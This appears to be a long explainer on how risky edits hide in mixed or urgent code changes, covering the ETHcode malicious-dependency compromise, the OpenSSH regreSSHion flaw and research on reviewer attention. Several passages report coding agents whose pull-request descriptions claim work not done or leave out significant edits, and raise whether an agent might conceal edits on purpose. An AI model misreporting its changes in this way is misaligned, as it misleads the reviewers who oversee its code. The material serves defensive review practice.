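# Risky edits hidden in urgent fixes and mixed code changes

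## Mixed changes and the ETHcode compromise

In code review, a second person reads an edit to a program before it becomes part of that program. Many teams treat review as their main safeguard against mistakes and sabotage. The reviewer normally has a description of what the edits are for and a display of the edited lines. That works well enough when the edits do one thing. When they do several, the reviewer has to decide where to look hardest, and will usually follow the description. A consequential line unrelated to the described work may then get little or no attention, whether an attacker put it there or its author never noticed that it was dangerous.

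### The pull request of 17 June 2025

ETHcode is an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Developers use it to test, debug and deploy smart contracts, the programs that run on Ethereum and related blockchains. The organisation 7finney released it in 2022, updated it about once a month until September 2024, and then stopped. On 17 June 2025, an outside contributor proposed an overhaul on GitHub, which hosts the project's code, under the title "Modernize codebase with viem integration and testing framework" (viem is a programming library for Ethereum).

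On GitHub, an offer like this is a pull request, or simply a change, which is a set of code edits that someone submits together for review and approval. A change contains one or more commits, which are recorded steps in the project's history. The reviewer reads the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds, removes and modifies. If the maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the project. ReversingLabs, the security company that uncovered the compromise, counted 43 commits and about 4,000 changed lines in the ETHcode pull request.

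A member of 7finney and Copilot, GitHub's AI code reviewer, reviewed the change. They asked for minor edits but found nothing suspicious. 7finney accepted the change, and it reached users in the next version of the extension.

Two of the 4,000 lines compromised the whole extension. One added a dependency (an outside package the project relies on) to `package.json`, the file that lists them. The other loaded that package, which was enough to run its code. The diff showed both lines but not the package's own code, and ReversingLabs point out that nobody could have known what the package did without downloading and examining it. OSV's *MAL-2025-5504* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, advises owners to treat any computer with the package installed as fully compromised.

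ETHcode had nearly 6,000 installs by ReversingLabs' count, and a little over 6,000 according to The Hacker News (2025). Visual Studio Code updates extensions automatically unless the user turns that off, so most of those users probably didn't have to do anything to receive the bad version. These figures count installations, not confirmed infections. The Hacker News also reports 495 downloads of the malicious package itself, but that number is a poor measure of the damage because the extension shipped with its own copy. Microsoft had pulled the extension from its marketplace by 26 June, after ReversingLabs reported the problem. On 28 June a maintainer submitted a change to remove the dependency, and a clean version followed on 1 July.

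The reviewers could have seen warning signs at the time. The contributor's GitHub account dated from the day of the pull request and had no earlier activity. The change also added a dependency that neither purpose in its title obviously required. A new entry in `package.json` was unremarkable in itself, because a testing framework and a new Ethereum library bring packages of their own. But a reviewer who had listed every added package and asked which stated purpose needed it would have been left with one unexplained. Opening that package would have settled the matter fairly quickly, because someone had scrambled its code to make it unreadable. ReversingLabs saw the same warning sign when they compared the extension's published versions from before and after the change.

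It is less clear which files Copilot reviewed. *GitHub Copilot code review*, a page by Qodo, which sells its own review tools, reports that GitHub lists dependency-management files among the file types Copilot does not review. If that was true in June 2025 and applied to `package.json`, the automatic review skipped one of the two lines, but neither condition is established. In any case, a team that relies on an automatic reviewer should find out which files it skips and have a person review them.

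### Review and approval

On GitHub, a reviewer can comment on a change, request changes to it, or approve it, and a project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges. Copilot's role in the ETHcode case was advisory. As of August 2025, GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* said that Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which did not count towards required approvals. A person therefore decided to accept the change. It is not known whether a clean report from Copilot made that decision easier.

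GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September 2026, as a public preview, that Copilot can now submit approvals that count towards a project's required number. The setting is off by default, and a Copilot approval, like a human one, lapses when somebody pushes new commits. Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the change is ready to approve, but this assessment has no formal weight. A project that turns on Copilot approvals and requires only one approval could accept a change like ETHcode's without any person having read the diff.

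When Copilot itself writes a change, however, and the project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked for the work. Another reviewer has to approve the change, though the rule does not affect how closely that reviewer reads it.

### What makes a change mixed

The ETHcode pull request was a mixed change, meaning that it served more than one purpose. It added a library, introduced a testing framework, removed old configuration and updated dependencies. Researchers mostly call such changes "tangled" or "composite", though their definitions differ a little in scope. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) applies the word to unrelated or loosely related edits in a single commit. In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply it to a patch, a whole body of edits that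 may later become several commits. The wider sense is more useful to a reviewer, because the decision to merge covers every commit in the pull request. Even if each of the 43 commits served a single purpose, the pull request would still be mixed.

A change is mixed if it serves more than one purpose, whatever its size. Renaming a function in 300 files produces a very long diff but serves only one purpose. Jiang and colleagues give a small example of a mixed change, a patch whose three small edits adjust how much a program writes to its log and also switch its default storage system. A reviewer who came for the logging might well pay little attention to the storage.

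Mixed changes are common, and most are not malicious. For example, a developer may restructure some code to make room for a new feature and submit both together. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) used this pairing in an experiment with reviewers. Mixed changes still have a bad reputation, and *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (2015) lists two of the problems they cause. Reviewers have to understand all the activities at once, and developers who want to undo one of them with a revert (a change that reverses an earlier one) also have to undo everything else in the commit.

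Coding agents, AI systems that write and submit code with little step-by-step direction, make both problems more frequent. Jiang and colleagues cite a Google figure that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, with engineers reviewing and approving it. They also cite a finding that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, are twice as large as those written by people. They argue that the reviewer of a large patch with several purposes has to separate the edits that should change the program's behavior from those that should preserve it. The patch's description helps only to the extent that it is complete.

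An incomplete description leaves room for a hidden edit, which is a consequential edit that the change's description does not lead the reviewer to expect. Calling an edit hidden does not imply a motive. The edit may be in full view in the diff, as both of ETHcode's decisive lines were, and its author may not have expected it either.

### Accident and intent

A mixed change may have been made in good faith and contain nothing dangerous, in which case the reviewer only needs some extra time to read it. It may have been made in good faith but contain a defect that its author overlooked. Or someone may have built it to get one edit past review, as happened to ETHcode.

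An overlooked defect can be as serious as a planted one. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to most of the world's Linux servers. In October 2020 its developers introduced a flaw that could let an attacker with no account take complete control of a server, though the attack was difficult to carry out. Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) disclosed the flaw in July 2024 and counted over 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the open internet. The developers had fixed the same weakness after a report in 2006 but, according to Qualys, later accidentally removed the code that the fix depended on.

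Miller (2025), one of OpenSSH's developers, explained in *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem* how an improvement to the program's logging introduced the regreSSHion vulnerability. OpenSSH's developers write their code first for OpenBSD, their own operating system, and then merge it by hand into a "portable" edition for Linux and other systems, which contains extra lines that OpenBSD does not need. Two of those extra lines were lost in a diff of roughly 500 lines. The developers review essentially all non-trivial changes before committing them, but nobody reviews the merge again afterwards. The reviewers had therefore read only the OpenBSD version of the logging change, which never contained the two lines. Comparing the two diffs would have exposed the loss. Miller notes that every portable commit carries a marker pointing to its OpenBSD original, which makes the comparison easy.

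Agents also break code by accident. Jiang and colleagues collected 453 agent-written patches that made previously passing tests fail. They selected the patches for that property, so the number doesn't measure how often this happens. The sample also includes only accidents that a test caught.

The OpenSSH case is close to a natural experiment on whether a careful reader can tell an overlooked defect from a planted one by studying the diff. Malmgren, a security contractor, read the same 500 lines and put the probability of deliberate concealment above 90% in *Followup on Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem* (2025). He based this mostly on the change itself. He thought the logging improvement was of little use, the implementation was needlessly complicated, and the size of the diff was suspiciously good cover. He also believed that no merge had taken place.

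On that last point, he was wrong about the project's routine. De Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, answered that this was a minor merge error in a process that Malmgren had not understood. Watson, who maintains OpenSSH for the Debian distribution of Linux, wrote that the argument would not have convinced him of ill intent. Miller added that the flaw would have made a poor back door, since attacks on it take hours, are very noisy and usually fail, and anybody could attempt them. Within about a day, Malmgren conceded that the available information could not settle the question, but he kept recommending that his clients replace the software because he could not rule out malice.

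Of the two explanations, the accidental one is much better supported. The support comes from outside the diff: the project's merge routine, the records of a second code repository, and the practical value of the flaw to an attacker. Malmgren took the long diff and the moved and renamed functions for signs of concealment, but ordinary restructuring of code looks the same.

In the ETHcode compromise, too, a well-meaning contributor who needed a helper package would have written two similar lines. The signs of an attack were the package's contents and the recently created account. The account's age is the weaker evidence, because honest contributors also start with new accounts. It also doesn't help when the dangerous edit comes from a colleague of ten years, or from a coding agent working under that colleague's name.

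This is why the same checks have to serve all three situations. A reviewer can find out what a line does and whether any stated purpose accounts for it without knowing who wrote it or what they intended. Asking a contributor why a package is there also accuses nobody. The drawback is that honest authors, who are surely the great majority, have to answer questions about harmless lines. Intent becomes important once a reviewer finds a problem, because an accident calls for a repair and perhaps a new test, while a planted edit also calls for a search through everything else the account has touched.

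### Three common carriers

Some kinds of change hide an edit especially well because they give the reviewer a legitimate reason to look elsewhere. An urgent fix (or hotfix) goes to a running system faster than the normal process allows, and its reviewer is focused on whether it will end the outage. A refactoring is meant to restructure code without changing what it does, and the reviewer's attention fades over hundreds of moved and renamed lines that should have no effect before it reaches the one line that does. A dependency update adds outside packages or changes their versions, and the reviewer looks at the names and version numbers in the diff while the code that will run is somewhere else.

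A single change can also combine several of the kinds of work that hide risky edits. ETHcode's modernisation was a general overhaul that included a dependency update, and the overhaul supplied nearly all of the 4,000 lines. OpenSSH's logging change moved almost as much code around as a pure refactoring would, but it also added a feature. The repair that 7finney's maintainer submitted on 28 June 2025 was an urgent fix to an extension that Microsoft had just removed from its marketplace. Nothing suggests that it contained anything besides the repair, but a team in that position badly wants to merge and would have had little patience for a reviewer who asked what else the change contained.

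## Telling whether a change is mixed

To tell whether a change is mixed, a reviewer can list every purpose given in the description before opening the diff, then match each edit to the purpose that would be incomplete without it. An edit that fits none of the purposes is unexplained until the author accounts for it. Listing the purposes first helps because someone who starts with the code can think up a plausible reason for nearly any line.

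### A worked example

Suppose the developers of an online shop receive a pull request with this description: "Fix crash when printing a label for an order with no address. Also rename label() to shipping_label(), because the old name was unclear." In the diff, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one.

```diff
 shipping.py
-def label(order):
+def shipping_label(order):
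+    if order.address is None:
+        return "Collect in store"
     return order.address.format()

 print_orders.py
-    text = label(order)
+    text = shipping_label(order)

 refunds.py
-    if amount > 100:
+    if amount > 1000:
         require_manager_approval()

 test_shipping.py
+def test_order_without_address():
+    order = Order(address=None)
+    assert shipping_label(order) == "Collect in store"
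```

The description gives two purposes, a fix and a rename, and the reviewer sorts the edits accordingly:

| Edit | Purpose |
|---|---|
| New function name in `shipping.py` and `print_orders.py` | Rename |
| Check for a missing address | Fix |
| New test | Fix |
| Refund limit raised from 100 to 1,000 | None |

The test calls the function by its new name, but it belongs under the fix, since nobody would have written it otherwise.

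The remaining edit raises the refund limit, so a refund of 500 would no longer need a manager's approval. Neither the crash nor the rename explains this edit. The author may have raised the limit while trying something out and forgotten to change it back, or the finance department may have asked for the increase last week. The reviewer can ask the author to remove the edit or state its purpose. If it stays, someone who knows the refund policy should look at it.

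Without the refund limit, the change would still have been mixed, but every edit would have matched a stated purpose. The list can also reveal a purpose with no edits under it, as it would have if the author had also promised to correct the invoice page.

Real leftovers are usually less obvious than this one. Tao and Kim's *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* describes a change to Ant, a tool for building software, in which one group of edits matched the developer's message and another did not. In the second group, the developer had renamed a parameter (the name a function gives to a value it receives), but the line that used it still had the old name, so the value no longer got through. The tests still passed, and the same developer noticed and fixed the mistake soon afterwards.

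They also found two changes to JFreeChart, a charting library, that each contained a one-line edit with a large effect on the program. One of these edits fixed an inverted condition. The message on both changes was "Synchronised with 1.0.x branch", which doesn't explain any of the individual edits. A reviewer who sees a description like that should ask for a better one before reading on.

### How often people mix purposes

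Published figures run from under 10% to about half, and much of the spread comes from how the researchers counted.

In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, Herzig and Zeller examined 3,047 bug-fixing commits from five open-source Java projects. They classified a commit as mixed or single-purpose only when they had no doubt, which left 2,498 undecided. Of the 549 they classified, 298 were mixed and 251 were single-purpose. The share of mixed commits would be 10% if all the undecided ones were single-purpose and 92% if all of them were mixed. Jaxen, the smallest project, was the only one in which they classified every commit, and 5 of its 31 (16%) were mixed.

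The 549 were probably not typical either. In many cases the commit message revealed the mixing, for example by naming two bug reports or mentioning that the author had also tidied up. A count made this way is most likely to miss mixing that the author didn't mention, which is the kind that matters most here.

Tao and Kim found that 78 of 453 changes from four Java projects were mixed, or 17%. The share was 8% in Ant and 29% in JFreeChart. JFreeChart's average change was more than five times as long as Ant's, which may explain part of the difference. They too relied mainly on the commit message and read the code when the message was unclear. They left out single-line changes, which raises the share a little.

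Most mixed commits have few purposes. In Herzig and Zeller's sample, 73% had two and 91% had no more than three. *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) cites earlier studies in which over 90% had three or fewer. The reviewer's list of purposes is therefore normally short for a single commit, but a pull request with 43 commits, like ETHcode's, can need a much longer one.

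*A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) classifies each changed line instead of giving the whole commit a yes-or-no verdict. It covers 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects, with nearly 290,000 changed lines. Participants marked every line as part of the repair, a test, documentation, a refactoring, a spacing change or an unrelated improvement. Four people labelled each commit independently, and a line's label counted if at least three of them chose it.

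According to the paper's abstract, only 17% to 32% of the changes in bug-fixing commits repaired the bug. In production code, meaning the program itself without its tests and examples, the share rose to 66% to 87%. (The body of the paper gives somewhat different ranges, 22% to 38% and 60% to 93%.) Much of the rest was tests (40% of all changed lines) and documentation (14%), which a reviewer would hope to see in a bug fix. Lines that labellers agreed were refactorings or unrelated improvements made up just over 2%.

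### Harmless and problematic mixing

Because so much of the extra material is useful, Herbold and colleagues distinguish "benign" from "problematic" tangling in commits used as research data. Tangling is benign if it does no harm to the research in question, and problematic if it leaves errors in the data that people can remove only by sorting the commit by hand.

Whether an edit counts as problematic mixing depends on the purpose of the research. Someone training software to write bug fixes can filter out tests, comments and spacing automatically, but a refactoring inside the fix gives the software a false example. By that standard, between 12% and 35% of the bugs in the data had problematic mixing. Someone who only wants to predict which file contains a bug can tolerate a refactoring as long as the file also contains part of the repair, which lowers the range to between 9% and 23%. Both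 ranges are wide because they allow for lines on which the labellers disagreed.

This explains much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Herbold and colleagues cite Herzig and Zeller for "at least 15%" of bug fixes, although Herzig and Zeller's abstract gives "up to 15%" and their confirmed cases make up 10% of the whole sample. Herbold and colleagues consider the estimate consistent with their own 12% to 35%, which rests on a similar definition. They also discuss two studies that counted changed files instead of commits and found 28% and 50%. The higher figure came from a team that treated every pure addition of code as unrelated to the fix, even if the addition was the fix. A team measuring its own rate should first decide whether a fix and its test count as one purpose or two.

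Researchers can exclude whole categories of file as harmless, but a reviewer can't, because the damage may be in a file outside the main program. One of the two decisive lines in the ETHcode case was in `package.json`, which the Java study's definition of "production code" would leave out because it covers only Java source files. For review, it makes more sense to call extra edits harmless once somebody has tied them to a stated purpose and checked that they do nothing else.

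People disagree about which edits serve the same purpose. Herzig and Zeller think developers should remain free to mix changes. If a misleading method name caused a bug, they argue, renaming the method is part of the fix. Tao and Kim quote developers who say that working out which edit belongs to which bug is hard and error-prone. These views are compatible. The rename is justified and can go under the fix, but the reviewer still has to confirm that it changes only the name on each line it touches.

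### When people cannot agree what an edit is for

On 14.3% of the lines in production code, Herbold and colleagues' labellers reached no agreement, with at least one of the four calling the line part of the repair. Some of this was carelessness, and the researchers could estimate how much. Where three people agreed and one did not, they treated the odd label as a slip. This gave a 9% chance of a slip for each label in production code. Since agreement took three matching labels out of four, two slips on the same line were enough to prevent it. The chance of exactly two is

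6 × 0.09² × 0.91² ≈ 0.04,

where 6 is the number of ways to pick two people out of four. Carelessness should therefore have spoiled about 4% of the lines. The actual figure was three and a half times as high.

The rest looks like real difference of opinion. Most of the disputes were over whether a line belonged to the repair, was a refactoring, or was an unrelated improvement. Suppose a developer repairs a faulty check and also moves it into its own function. Two readers who both understand the code may disagree about whether the move was part of a decent repair, or whether the repair needed only one line and the rest was tidying. The labellers were aware of this difficulty. Of the 35 who answered a survey, 55% estimated that they had been unsure about between 11% and 20% of the lines.

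A tool that detects refactorings did not reliably separate them from bug repairs. It had marked 23,682 lines as refactoring before the labelling began, but the labellers agreed that more than a fifth of those lines were part of the bug repair. This was an early version of the tool, and a newer one may do better.

These labellers needed programming experience but no knowledge of the particular projects. A reviewer on the project knows more and can ask the author, so 14.3% is probably too high for ordinary review. Some edits will still be doubtful, and the reviewer should group them with the leftovers. A doubtful line grouped with the fix would benefit from whatever trust the reviewer has in the fix. If a line grouped with the leftovers turns out to belong to the fix, the only harm is one extra question.

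### Changes written by coding agents

Agents seem to combine tasks more often than people do, though the size of the gap depends on how one counts tests. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 567 that the same developers had made without it. They sorted a sample of the accepted requests by purpose and found that 85 of the 213 made with the agent had several purposes (39.9%), compared with 27 of the 221 made without it (12.2%).

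The most common combinations were a new feature with tests, a refactoring with tests, and a bug fix with tests. Under the method described above, a fix and its test share a purpose. The agent's requests also involved tests about four times as often as people's, so part of the gap comes from the agent writing more tests. The comparison reverses when only refactorings mixed into fixes are counted. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) reports them in 21% of agents' patches and 37% of people's.

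The 39.9% is still striking because maintainers had merged every request in that sample, including those that served several purposes.

Studies of rejected requests offer limited evidence because most rejections have no stated reason. In Watanabe and colleagues' data, 92 of the agent's 567 requests failed, 59 of them without any explanation and only three for being too large. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read 654 rejected requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people, and found no stated reason for 67.9% of them. Size was the reason for eight of the agents' 545 rejections (1.5%) and for none of the people's.

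Nakashima and colleagues list excessive size among the reasons for failure that occurred only with agents. This is weak evidence that agents and people differ. If people's requests failed for size at the same 1.5% rate as agents' requests, a sample of 109 would still contain no such case about one time in five. Seven of the eight agent cases also came from a single agent, Claude Code.

The largest of these studies, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), covers 33,596 requests from five agents, of which maintainers merged 71%. The researchers examined 600 of the unmerged requests by hand. Of these, 228 received no meaningful human engagement, 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed automated checks. The study has no category for mixed changes, though it quotes a complaint from one maintainer who asked for smaller requests. Unmerged requests tended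 to be larger, but only modestly. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites another analysis in which, for every agent, larger changes were less likely to be merged.

So a team shouldn't count on maintainers to reject mixed requests, whether they come from agents or people. It also can't learn much about its own habits from old rejections unless its reviewers write down their reasons.

### When the description and the code disagree

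The reviewer starts the list of purposes from the description, and agents now write many of the descriptions. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, the median description was 355 words for the agent's pull requests and 56 for the others. A longer description gives the reviewer more purposes to list, but only if it is complete.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 requests from five agents with an automatic score. The score combines three comparisons:

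- whether the amount of text suits the amount of code
- whether the kinds of file that the text mentions were among those changed
- whether the wording fits the type of task

By this measure, 406 requests, or 1.7%, had descriptions that clearly did not match the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The true share is probably higher. When the researchers tested the score against 600 requests they had labelled by hand, about a quarter of its alarms were false, but it missed 45% of the real mismatches. Correcting for both errors gives a rough estimate of 2.4%.

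The type of mismatch matters more to a reviewer than the total. The researchers sorted 432 requests with partial or complete mismatches, and in 45% the description listed work that was not in the code. This wastes the reviewer's time, but a missing edit can't itself do damage. In 22% the description left out significant changes, which is how an edit becomes hidden. This type was the most common among refactoring requests, at about 40%.

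Reviewers catch some of these mismatches. Maintainers merged 28% of the clearly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80% of the rest. But Copilot accounts for most of the difference. It produced 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those. Most of its mismatches were claims about work it hadn't done, which a reviewer can spot fairly easily. Maintainers merged 107 of the 172 mismatched requests from the other four agents, or 62%.

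*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that agents' descriptions matched their diffs about as well as people's did, or slightly better. The study used language models to score the similarity in meaning between description and diff for 24,014 merged requests from agents and 5,081 from people. Agents averaged 0.94 against 0.93 for people on one model, and 0.83 against 0.78 on another. On this evidence, reviewers have no reason to trust agents' descriptions less than human ones in general.

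Neither method would be much use against a single bad line, because both score the description against the change as a whole. A diff of 4,000 lines can match its description almost perfectly while one line does something else. ETHcode's pull request added the new library and testing framework that its description listed, so it would probably have scored well. Gong and colleagues suggest that reviewers check whether a description seems too brief for the amount of code. That is a sensible quick test for a careless description, but it doesn't replace going through the edits one at a time.

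Both studies, like those of rejected pull requests by Ehsani and colleagues and Nakashima and colleagues, use a public collection whose agent-written pull requests date from the first seven months of 2025. The agents in use now are newer, and their rates may be higher or lower.

None of this research examined whether a model leaves edits out of its description on purpose. An omission looks the same in the data whether the agent lost track of the edit, summarised it badly or withheld it, so the mismatch counts can neither show nor rule out deliberate concealment. As with OpenSSH, the evidence would have to come from outside the diff, for instance from the agent's instructions and a log of its actions.

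Asking the author about a leftover edit is also less useful when the author is an agent. The agent will usually give a reason, but that reason is also generated text, so the reviewer has to check it against the code, as with the original description. The person who gave the agent its task can at least confirm whether anyone asked for the edit.

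## What reviewers notice in a large or mixed change

Sorting a diff by purpose works only if the reviewer reads every edit carefully, and reviewers rarely do. File order, the size of the change and how reviewers understand their task all affect which edits they read carefully.

Many changes get no visible scrutiny. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. Only 26,685 of them (12%) had received a review comment from anyone other than a bot. Some reviewers no doubt read a change closely and had nothing to say, but silent reading leaves no trace in a project's records, so large studies usually have to measure attention by comments.

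### Where reviewers start

GitHub and Gerrit, another popular review tool, list changed files alphabetically by folder and name, so `docs/install.md` comes before `src/payments.py` even if the payments file matters more. According to earlier research that Fregnan and colleagues cite, most reviewers start at the top of that list.

Many reviewers don't go through files in the order listed. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) report that 42.4% of the 1,355 developers they surveyed said they followed the alphabetical order, while the rest said they used another approach. They also cite a study of GitHub reviews in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from the listed order, often starting with the largest diffs, the tests, or files connected to the description.

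Starting from the description is a sensible way to understand a change, but in a mixed change it probably means the reviewer reaches a hidden edit last. By then the reviewer has already formed a view of what the change does, and may be tired.

Attention is also uneven within a file. Fregnan and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which programmers spent the most time on function calls, conditions, loops and function declarations. Some of those programmers were reading code to summarise it, so the pattern may differ in review. If it holds, a changed number in a settings file would get less attention than a changed function call, though it can do as much damage.

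### The same defect in the first file and the last

Files further down the list get fewer comments. In Fregnan and colleagues' data, this held even after they allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting, and whether the file was a test, since tests attract fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet. The later files might still have needed fewer comments, so the researchers ran an experiment in which they moved the same defect from one end of the list to the other.

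They asked 106 participants, 72 of them software developers, to review a Java change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a defect, which the participants did not know. One defect was a corner case, meaning a mistake that shows up only at the edge of a range. In simplified form:

```java
// Customers at level 2 to 4 receive a 10% discount.
if (membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) {
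    discountRate = 0.1;
}
```

One defect denied the discount to customers at exactly level 2, who should have received it. The other was in a list of shipping rates by country, where the UK entry lacked the `break` statement needed to end it, so the program ran on into the next instruction and doubled the cost. The discount file came first and the shipping file last for 56 participants, and the researchers swapped the two files for the other 50.

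| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case (discount) | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` (shipping) | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Position made a clear difference to the corner case. The difference for the missing `break` was small enough to be chance.

Fregnan and colleagues report the first result as 64% lower odds of finding the defect when its file came last. The odds, meaning the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, were 34/22 (1.55) when the file came first and 18/32 (0.56) when it came last. The probability of finding it fell by less, from 61% to 36%, or about two fifths. People easily confuse the two. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, restate the finding as a defect being "64% more likely to be detected" in the first file, but by the counts it was 69% more likely.

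Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two defects take different kinds of effort to find. A reviewer has to read the comment, understand the condition and compare them to see the corner case. An experienced programmer can spot a missing `break` from the structure of the code, without knowing what the code is for. One participant who found the missing `break` reported learning to check for it after making the same mistake.

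That explanation is plausible, but the experiment was too small to confirm that position affects the two defects differently. The published counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 3.1 for the odds ratio of position's effect on the missing `break`. That range includes both no effect (1.0) and an effect as large as the corner case's (2.75). Position can therefore matter a good deal for a defect that takes some reasoning to find, but whether it matters for a familiar pattern is still unknown.

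Participants also kept the first file on screen longer than the last, for an average of 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1. When the researchers asked afterwards, 73% said that the position of the corner case had made no difference to whether they found it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, which asked about the default order in general, 64% were worried that it made them miss bugs or were unsure whether it did. The groups and questions were different, but developers seem more willing to believe that the problem exists than that it affects them. A reviewer's feeling of having read everything evenly is therefore weak evidence that they did.

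One easy precaution is to review the files a second time in reverse order. Neither study tested this, but it at least means the last files are read first on one pass.

### What happens as the number of files grows

Five files is a small change. The best recent evidence on larger ones is the main study in *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman and colleagues, September 2026), which covers 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each pull request had at least two files and at least one reviewer.

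Each additional file in a pull request went with about 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. To see what this means for a change with ten more files, multiply the odds by 0.913 ten times:

0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Suppose that a file had a 50% chance of a comment. Its odds were then 1 to 1, and they fall to 0.40 to 1. Converting back to a probability gives

0.40 / (1 + 0.40) ≈ 0.29,

or 29%. Multiplying the 50% itself by 0.40 would give 20%, which is wrong because the 8.7% applies to odds. The two calculations come closer together for rarer events. A 10% chance, which is likely to be nearer the truth for most files, falls to 4.3%.

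This is an association, and part of it may be arithmetic. A reviewer who writes three comments on every change will comment on a smaller share of the files in a large one, even if they read every file with equal care. The figure is consistent with reviewers reading less closely as changes grow, but it doesn't prove that they do.

Rahman and colleagues also examined whether files in later positions were more likely to have latent bugs, meaning bugs that the earlier review had missed. They counted a file as having one if the next pull request that modified it included a commit to that file whose message contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash". By this measure, the rate rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth.

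That's a small rise for such a long list, and the measure is rough because the later fix may have dealt with an older defect or a new requirement. The researchers also did not control for how complicated each file was, and complicated files need more fixes wherever they come in the alphabet. The high starting point is misleading because the sample consists of files that somebody modified again. It does not show that reviewers miss a bug in more than half of all files.

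The effect in the pull requests is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is small enough to warrant caution about the experimental result. If the drop from 61% to 36% were typical of defects in general, one might expect a clearer effect in a third of a million pull requests. Noisy labels and reviewers who ignore the listed order would both make the effect harder to detect. Position may also matter a lot for a few subtle defects and very little for the rest.

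The results for size don't support the assumption that the smallest changes are the safest. Pull requests with two or three files had latent-bug rates above 60%, compared with 35.1% for those with ten files and more than 59% for those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change gives reviewers too little context and a very large one gives them too much to take in. They warn against treating ten files as a target. Another possible explanation is that many tiny changes are quick repairs to troublesome files, which soon need another repair no matter who reviews them.

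Comments were not associated with fewer later bugs either. After adjusting for size, files that the researchers counted as having a latent bug had 17% higher odds of having received a comment. This doesn't show that the comments were useless. Reviewers presumably comment more on difficult files, which go wrong more often, and the same files might have had more bugs without the comments. Still, a long discussion should give little reassurance to someone about to approve a change, particularly about the files that nobody discussed.

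### Security flaws that nobody asked about

Size and order can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers also miss serious flaws in short changes that do only one thing. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a 160-line Java change for registering users of a web service. The change contained two security flaws. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method with well-known weaknesses.

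One group received no special instructions. The researchers told the other three groups that they were interested in security, and also gave two of them a checklist.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
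| The same, with a checklist of 7 relevant items | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Counting both flaws together, participants whose instructions mentioned security found 54% of the flaws, about four and a half times the 12% found by participants without those instructions. Braz and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a flaw, but eight is the odds ratio. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference, although both checklists included items that pointed to these flaws.

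Participants who received no instructions and missed the password in the log most often said they were focusing on something other than security. One was looking at structure and readability. Those who missed MD5 most often said they lacked the knowledge, and three people thought checking for such things was someone else's job. The only uninstructed participant who noticed the password works at a bank that emails its staff warnings about this mistake.

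These reviewers were reading a short, single-purpose change with nothing in it meant to distract them. They mostly missed the flaws because they weren't looking for that kind of problem or didn't know enough to recognise it.

A pull request's description may affect reviewers much as the instructions did in this experiment. The title of the ETHcode pull request described the change as modernising the codebase, which could lead a reviewer to think about structure and compatibility. Braz and colleagues did not vary the description, so its effect is an inference from their result. A permanent reminder about security may also work less well than their instructions did. In an experiment, a request to look for security problems is a strong hint that there are some, but a developer who sees the same reminder on every pull request will probably stop noticing it.

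Reviewers who aren't told to look for security flaws can do much better when the flaw is well known. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 participants to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays, without mentioning security. Eighty participants got a version open to SQL injection, an attack in which outside text becomes part of a database command. Programming textbooks have warned about it for years, and 52 of the 80 (65%) found the flaw. The other 66 got a version that failed to reject a negative number, which let users gain something they shouldn't. Only 14 of them (21%) noticed.

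The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the negative number, only 7 did. After the warning, 60 participants, 41% of the total, had still not found the vulnerability.

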